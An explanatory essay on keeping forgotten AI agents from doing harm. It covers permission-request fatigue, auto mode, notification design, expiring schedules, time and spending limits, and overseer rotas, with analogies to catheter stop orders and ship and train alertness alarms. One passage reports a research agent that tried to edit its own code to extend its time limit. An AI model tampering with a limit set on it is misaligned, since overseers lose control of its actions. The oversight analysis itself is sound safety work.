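Even the testers who had seen few requests let most of the dangerous commands through, so fatigue can't be the only cause. They knew they weren't working on their own projects, and some may have assumed that nothing could go wrong. The drop from 17% to 5% fits habituation, but the late group may also have contained more people who click quickly, since they get through more requests. Anthropic was also making the case for a product that replaces these requests. Still, the testers knew they were being evaluated,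 which should have made them more careful than usual.

In a survey of people who use agents at work by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and the researchers think the true share is probably higher. When asked another question, 47.7% said they believed they read requests carefully, while 20.6% said they approved them by default. One interviewee said the requests all looked similar "after a while", and "I stopped caring". But more than three-quarters of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If so, people are saving their attention for these requests rather than simply losing it, although the testers' results suggest they overestimate how well they do this.

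Many users turn off some or all permission requests. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point either switched Claude Code into a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions begin in the mode that skips permission checks.

In August Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on most of its subscription plans. An automatic check now reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, and it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers had seen. On that evidence, it is much better at stopping dangerous commands than a tired person. But permission requests also used to bring the user back to the agent every few minutes, whether or not the requests mattered. In auto mode the agent works longer without sending a message, so users have to remember to check its progress.

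Auto mode may not stop the agent from deleting the customer records either. In the design Anthropic described, the agent can edit files inside the project folder without any check, on the grounds that developers can review such changes afterwards. If the customer file is in that folder and the agent edits it directly, the developer isn't asked to approve the edit, and nothing blocks it.

Reminders to check would wear off in the same way. An hourly message that the agent is still working would bring the developer back at first, but she would nearly always find nothing wrong, and after a few weeks she would swipe the message away without thinking. Fewer, more informative reminders should stay effective for longer. The developer is more likely to stop and think about "412 customers deleted" than about "still working", and the wording will be different next time.

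### Making a look cheaper

In *Calm Agent*, Jin and colleagues accept that a person will give a background task only a few seconds at a time, and try to make those seconds enough. Someone returning to an agent often has to find the right window, read back through a conversation and type a new request. People in Laera and colleagues' experiment checked less when checking carried a penalty, so making agents easier to check should lead people to check them more.

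Their proposal gives the user three ways to deal with a running task. The user can *delegate* by stating or revising a goal in words, *adjust* by using a ready-made control such as a pause button, or *check* by reading the task's state without giving any instruction. All three use one stored record of the task's goal, constraints, current state, available actions and history. If the agent can't establish the current state, the display should show that clearly.

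Jin and colleagues built a desktop prototype called Orvlet. It shows each task as a small label at the edge of the screen, with a status and one main button, and the label opens into a larger card. When the agent needs information, its question appears at the edge of the screen, without taking over the keyboard, and stays until the user reads or dismisses it. That would suit the developer who notices a question while presenting and wants a reminder to answer it afterwards.

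The paper illustrates the design with four scenarios but reports no user study, so we don't know whether it works. The scenarios are also easy: playing music, showing clocks and a countdown, looking up how many people have starred a software project, and comparing two share prices. A listener notices at once when the music stops. But someone whose agent is rebuilding reports needs a status that shows if the agent has made a mistake, and a label at the edge of the screen has little room for that.

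The design also has a weakness as a reminder. After three seconds without activity, the labels fade to half transparency to avoid distracting the user. Cues work better when they stand out, so faded labels will bring back fewer people who have forgotten the task. Jin and colleagues recognise this conflict but don't resolve it. They suggest that urgent decisions warrant stronger signals, but several agents may each have a reasonable request at the same time. Combining the requests reduces interruptions but can delay an urgent one.

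### One notification, rewritten

Anthropic's documentation includes a sample of the text that Claude Code sends with a permission request. The title is "Permission needed" and the message is "Claude needs your permission". A developer with three agents running can't tell from this which one is waiting, what it wants or whether she can leave it until after the meeting. Suppose the agent with the customer records has to ask before it overwrites the original file. The same notification could read:

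| Part | Sample text | Rewritten for the customer records |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Permission needed | Customer clean-up: approve or refuse the new file |
| Message | Claude needs your permission | The new file leaves out 412 of 3,100 customers, all without a phone number. It will replace the only copy. The monthly reports won't start until you answer. |
| Buttons | | See the 412 customers / Refuse / Approve |

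The title names both the job and the action, in line with Guynn, McDaniel and Einstein's result. The number is included so that the developer, who never meant to delete anyone for lacking a phone number, can see the mistake without opening her laptop. Salerno and colleagues advise makers of agents to show in each request whether the user can undo the action, and "the only copy" shows that she can't. The last sentence lets her decide whether to answer now or finish presenting first, because the agent will do no further damage while it waits.

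After a week of approving requests, she may press the first button out of habit, without reading, so the first button here opens the list of customers.

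## Which designs keep a forgotten agent from doing harm?

Even if the developer never sees that rewritten notification, her customer file is safe because the agent can't replace it until she answers. An ordinary reminder leaves the agent running if she ignores it, but a design that stops the agent doesn't depend on her remembering. Hospitals have tried both approaches with a much simpler device, and researchers have measured the results.

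### Catheters that nobody remembered

A urinary catheter, a tube that drains the bladder, keeps draining whether or not the patient still needs it, and the risk of infection rises with each extra day. *Reducing Unnecessary Urinary Catheter Use* (2013), a review from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, explains why so many stay in too long. In most hospitals, a catheter stays in until a doctor notices it, realises that the patient no longer needs it and writes an order, and a nurse then takes it out.

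At four university-affiliated hospitals, researchers asked 256 doctors and medical students which of their patients had a catheter the previous afternoon, and checked the answers by examining each patient. Of 469 patients, 117 had a catheter. In 88 of 319 answers about these patients (28%), the doctor or student didn't know about the catheter. They missed it more often when the patient didn't need it (44 of 108 answers, or 41%) than when the patient did (44 of 211, or 21%).

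Some of these doctors may never have known about the catheter, because a colleague put it in without telling them. Two or three people answered for each patient, so one person not knowing doesn't mean that nobody knew. Doctors may have been less aware of unneeded catheters because they remove the ones they know about, which leaves mostly the ones they don't. Similarly, if people turn off the useless agents they remember, the useless ones still running could mostly be those they have forgotten.

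Hospitals have two main remedies for forgotten catheters. Reminders, such as a daily checklist or a sticker on the patient's chart, alert staff that a catheter is still in place. Stop orders work like automatic expiry, making removal the default after a set time, often 24 to 48 hours, unless a doctor or nurse decides the patient still needs the catheter. According to AHRQ, staff can easily ignore reminders, so some hospitals went further.

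*Systematic review and meta-analysis* (Meddings and colleagues, 2010) pooled the early studies of both remedies. The table shows the pooled results alongside those of a randomised trial and a large hospital programme.

| Evidence | Time with a catheter | Infections | Catheters put back in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meddings and colleagues: 14 studies of reminders or stop orders | 37% shorter (2.61 days) | 52% fewer per day with a catheter | About the same |
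| Randomised trial of stop orders: 692 patients in three Ontario hospitals | 1.34 days shorter | 19.0% of patients, against 20.2% with usual care | 8.6%, against 7.0% with usual care |
| Programme in four phases at one medical centre, 2011–2015 | 28% less for the same number of days in hospital | 82% fewer for the same number of days in hospital | 3.25%, down from 3.66% |

An update that pooled 11 studies put the reduction in infections at 53%, a figure repeated in US guidance for hospitals, *Strategies to prevent catheter-associated urinary tract infections in acute-care hospitals*. Reminders and stop orders may not account for the whole reduction, because five of the studies also included efforts to stop staff from inserting unnecessary catheters.

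The pooled studies also don't show that stop orders work better than reminders. Meddings and colleagues found that stop orders reduced catheter time by 0.30 standard deviations, a statistically significant effect. Reminders reduced it by 1.54 standard deviations, about five times as much, but that result was not statistically significant. The published p-values imply a plausible range of about 0.1 to 0.5 for stop orders and from slightly below zero to 3.2 for reminders, so either could be more effective.

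The Ontario trial gives cleaner evidence because it assigned stop orders to patients at random. A stop order was a prewritten instruction for staff to remove the catheter if the patient didn't meet certain criteria. Patients with stop orders spent 1.69 fewer days with a catheter they didn't need, but infections hardly differed between the groups. The true effect could be anything from a third fewer infections to a third more. *Automatic stop orders reduced duration of indwelling urinary catheterisation in hospital*, a short commentary on the trial, notes that the researchers had infection data for fewer than 80% of the patients. It is therefore easier to show that a design stops a forgotten process sooner than to show that it prevents the harm the process does.

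The medical centre's programme began with staff training, then added electronic tracking and an alert about how long each catheter had been in. In the last phase, catheter orders expired automatically, and staff also had to consider alternatives and choose a reason before inserting a catheter. The total time patients spent with catheters fell by 28%, and the number of new catheters fell by 26%. The average catheter stayed in for about 3.6 days both before and after, so nearly all of the reduction came from inserting fewer catheters. If agents are similar, requiring people to state a purpose before launch might help as much as automatic expiry.

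A trial at NewYork-Presbyterian's hospitals could show the effect of expiry alone. According to *Clinical Decision Support to Reduce Catheter Associated Urinary Tract Infections* (2021), it randomly assigned patients to catheter orders that expired after 48 hours or to orders without that feature. BiotechHunter's page on the trial lists 79,369 participants and a completion date of April 2023, but no results seem to have been published.

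Stopping too early can also do harm. If staff remove a catheter that a patient still needs, they have to insert another, which is uncomfortable and carries its own risks. Researchers have measured this harm much less well than the benefits of stopping. AHRQ reports that only four of the 14 pooled studies counted reinsertions, and none of 12 later ones did. In the Ontario trial, the difference in reinsertions could easily be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a stop order doubling them.

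A hospital stop order also needs somebody to carry it out. In *Exploring Barriers and Facilitators*, intensive-care nurses in Saudi Arabia said they waited for a doctor's approval even when the rules allowed them to remove a catheter themselves. One followed the doctors' decisions "to avoid any arguments or conflict". Agents have an advantage because software can end a run without a person having to act.

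### Proof that someone is there

Ships and trains have a stricter arrangement, in which the person in charge must show every few minutes, or even every few seconds, that they are still alert. IMO's *Performance Standards for a Bridge Navigational Watch Alarm System (BNWAS)* (2002), from the UN's shipping agency, sets out how the alarm on a ship's bridge should work if the officer on watch does nothing:

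1. The alarm stays silent for a set time of between 3 and 12 minutes.
2. A light flashes on the bridge.
3. Fifteen seconds later, an alarm sounds on the bridge.
4. After another 15 seconds, an alarm sounds in the quarters of the captain or a back-up officer, loudly enough to wake them.
5. After another 90 seconds, an alarm sounds for other crew members who could take over.

A single action by the officer cancels the sequence and restarts the silent period. The alarm alerts one person after another until somebody responds, but it never stops the ship.

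A train can simply stop if its driver becomes unresponsive. With the German device that Peter and colleagues describe, the driver holds down a control and has to release it briefly at least every 30 seconds. Otherwise, a lamp lights at 30 seconds, a horn sounds at 32.5 and the train stops automatically after 35. Letting go for more than five seconds also triggers the emergency brake. The train therefore stops whether a driver who collapses keeps pressing the control or lets go of it.

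People can respond to such devices without being fully awake. After two freight trains collided near Sugar Valley, Georgia, in 1990, investigators thought the driver might have responded to the device's familiar warning light while half asleep. Touching the wiper switch, for example, would have reset the timer. According to the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, the railway regulator had by 1997 begun research into a modification that would prevent drivers from resetting the device while dozing. Occupational Health & Safety's *NTSB Issues Urgent Safety Recommendations to Ensure Alertness Devices Work as Intended* (2015) reports that the NTSB found the timer could still restart after actions that didn't show the driver was paying attention.

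Japan's transport accident investigator, the JTSB, describes a captain who dozed off alone on the bridge of a small cargo ship, which then hit a much larger one. The bridge had an alarm meant to sound when its sensor detected no movement, but the sensor pointed too low and picked up the movements of the captain's body and legs, so the alarm stayed silent. The captain had believed the alarm would go off if he fell asleep, and the JTSB thinks this made him less alert. In another case, the alarm was set to sound after seven minutes without movement, and a tanker ran onto a reef before then. Its crew later shortened the limit to three minutes.

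Other crews turn the alarm off. *Circumvention of navigational safeguards* (2023), by MAIB, the UK's marine accident investigator, reviews 81 collisions, groundings and similar accidents. In 20 of them, an officer had been alone on watch at night or in poor visibility, or somebody had disabled the alarm, or both. Crews often saw the alarm as a nuisance. MAIB lists as a contributing factor alarms that need a deliberate action to reset, rather than resetting when they detect movement or use of the bridge equipment. But in the Japanese collision, the alarm stayed quiet because it responded to movement. Making an alarm harder to reset reduces the chance that a sleeping person will reset it, but makes people more likely to look for ways around it.

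These accident reports can't show how well the alarms work overall, because when an alarm wakes an officer in time, there is no accident to investigate.

The comparison with agents is also loose, because these devices are for people who are supposed to be at their posts, while the developer is supposed to be in her meeting. If she had to press a button every ten minutes, she might as well watch the agent. But the devices do suggest how she could renew an agent's permission to run. A "Continue" button on her phone is like the wiper switch, since she can press it without taking anything in. IMO allows officers to reset the alarm only from parts of the bridge with a proper view of the sea. Similarly, the button could go below the list of the agent's changes, so that she has to scroll past the list to reach it. She could still do that without reading, but she could no longer renew from the lock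 screen.

### Stops for agents

An agent that runs on a schedule is most like a catheter, because it has no natural end. Suppose the developer's agent answers customers' emails every morning, and its schedule expires each Friday unless she renews it. If she forgets, the agent stops, so it can't keep promising refunds for months. But customers will also stop getting replies, and she may not notice, because an agent that has stopped can look the same as one with nothing to report. She therefore needs to get a message when the schedule expires, and ideally a colleague should get it too. If she has renewed the schedule 20 times without finding a problem, she will probably renew it the next time without checking the agent's work.

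An agent can also pause whenever its user leaves the page. This is the nearest software equivalent of the train driver's control, and it suits a short, risky step such as making a payment. It works poorly for long jobs. Pu and colleagues' participants left the agent's tab during almost half of their waits, and this design would have interrupted each of those runs. It would stop the 4 pm agent as soon as the developer opened her slides. It also fails when the user leaves the page open but looks at their phone, because the agent keeps running unwatched.

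A limit on running time works even when the user is looking elsewhere, but the agent must not be able to change it. In 2024, the software company Sakana AI introduced an agent for automating scientific research that let users limit how long each experiment ran. Passi and Singh recount that when experiments went over the limit in testing, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Under IMO's standard, which includes a similar precaution against crews, only the captain should be able to change the length of the silent period, and the equipment should be tamper-proof.

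Spending limits work the same way, except that the agent stops when it has used a set amount of money or computing. Foster lists runaway resource use as a recurring failure of agents and argues that budgets should be a basic part of how agents run. A budget would soon stop an agent that would otherwise repeat the same failed step all night. It would not prevent a mistake that uses almost none of the budget, such as deleting 412 customer records. Foster also points out that the limits on conventional programs apply regardless of whether the work is worth continuing. A fixed budget will therefore stop a good job that is nearly finished as readily as a useless loop.

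The remaining option is to make the agent stop before any irreversible step. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it promised that ChatGPT would request permission before "actions of consequence" and that users could interrupt it at any time. Passi and Singh object that a pause button is useless unless the user can tell what the agent has done and when to press it. This is a strong objection to relying on interruptions, which require somebody to be watching, but it applies less to permission requests, because the agent waits for an answer even if the user has forgotten about it.

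It is hard to decide which steps are dangerous. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, might not treat deleting customers from a file in the project folder as dangerous. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends setting out in advance what an agent may do without approval. The developer could give her agent a copy of the customer file and no permission to change the original. The agent then couldn't replace the original without her, so neither of them would have to recognise a dangerous step.

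Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that an agent finish a sensible unit of work and then show the user all the changes together. The developer would get fewer requests that she might approve by habit, and she would see the 412 deletions as a group, which is more alarming than seeing them one at a time. Mitchell and colleagues add that when a step has serious consequences, the agent could offer several options instead of one proposal to accept or reject.

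Automated monitors can halt an agent when no person is present, but only for problems they recognise.

### Handing the agent to someone else

Mitchell and colleagues propose that several people take shifts overseeing an agent on high-stakes or long-running tasks, so that each can rest. They also recommend enforced breaks, and moving people between tasks or between doing the same task with and without AI. Theirs is a position paper, and they did not test these measures on people who oversee agents.

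With a rota, a colleague on shift watches the agent as their main job while the developer is in her meeting, so the colleague doesn't have to remember to check it in the middle of other work. The handover can still fail, because each developer may think the other is watching the agent, as the adults did in some of the hot-car cases. Each shift therefore needs one named person, who stays responsible until the next person accepts. If nobody accepts, the software can stop the agent or call a third person, as the ship's alarm does.

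Asking two people to check the same agent may be less reliable than it seems, because people may try less hard to remember when they know a colleague is also checking. If one person alone forgets 30% of the time, two people who forget independently at that rate would both forget only 9% of the time. But if sharing the job raises each person's rate of forgetting to 55%, both would forget about 30% of the time, as often as one person alone.

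Shifts are also expensive. In the illustrative refund agent example, a fault occurs every 20 hours and does $40 of harm for each hour it goes unnoticed. An agent left alone for 16 hours overnight would do about $256 of harm on average, while paying someone $48 an hour to watch it would cost $768. Even an overseer who caught every fault immediately would have to watch more than three such agents to prevent more harm than their shift costs.

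Human overseers probably wouldn't catch every fault, since people get bored watching a screen when nothing goes wrong. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer spots them, and using a miss as a signal for a break or a change of shift. They acknowledge that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the results to judge overseers' performance.

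The table compares the designs. The evidence column is about how well each design protects against forgetting, and most of that evidence comes from outside AI.

| Design | What the person must still remember | What happens if they forget | Cost | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule that expires unless renewed | To renew it | The agent stops running | Useful work ends, perhaps unnoticed; people may renew by habit | Moderate that it shortens unneeded running, weak that it reduces harm (catheter stop orders) |
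| Pause when the user leaves the page | To come back | The agent waits | Interrupts almost every long job; an open page doesn't prove that anyone is watching | Weak (accident reports from ships and trains, with no success rate) |
| Time limit | To restart unfinished work | The agent stops at the limit | Halts slow but good work; people may set the limit too high | Weak (arithmetic, and one agent that tried to extend its limit) |
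| Spending limit | To add money or restart | The agent stops when the money runs out | Halts expensive but good work; misses cheap mistakes | Weak (Foster's argument) |
| Required stop before an irreversible step | To answer the request | The agent waits before that step | Work stalls; people may approve by habit; some steps may escape the rule | Strong that people approve carelessly, untested for people who forget |
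| Rota of overseers | To take over the shift | The agent stops or a third person gets a call, but only if somebody has arranged this | Wages; each person may rely on the other | None yet (Mitchell and colleagues' proposal) |

### The 4 pm agent with an expiry

Suppose the developer sets her agent to stop at 5 pm unless she renews it. She forgets, so it stops after cleaning the customer file but before starting the reports. When she remembers at 6:15, she opens the file and sees that 412 customers are missing. Without the expiry, she would have found a message that the reports were ready, and might have sent them out.

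The expiry can't restore records the agent deletes before 5, so she also has to give the agent a copy of the file to work on. She can set the expiry and make the copy at 4 pm, while she still has the job in mind.

Usually, though, the agent will have done nothing wrong when it stops at 5. She will restart it at 6:15 and get correct reports at 7:15 instead of 6. In *SWE-chat*, roughly one session in eight had a success rating below 50. If her runs go wrong at that rate, the expiry will delay seven good sets of reports for every wrong set it prevents. If each delay costs her $10, the expiry is worthwhile only if a wrong set would cost more than $70.

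How often she forgets doesn't affect that comparison, because the expiry halts the agent only when she hasn't come back. An expiry worth setting for someone who forgets one check in 20 is also worth setting for someone who forgets one in three, who gains more from it. So she can decide whether to set one without knowing how good her memory is.

She needs to choose the right expiry time. If the agent finishes the clean-up in 40 minutes, it will start on the reports at 4:40 and be a third of the way through when it stops at 5. A required stop between the two stages would avoid this, since it takes effect whenever the clean-up ends. The expiry would still be a useful backup in case the agent gets stuck in a loop and never finishes the clean-up.

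Both stops depend on how she responds to the request. If it arrives while she is presenting and she taps "Continue" to clear it from her screen, the agent will build the reports without the 412 customers, as it would have done with no stop.
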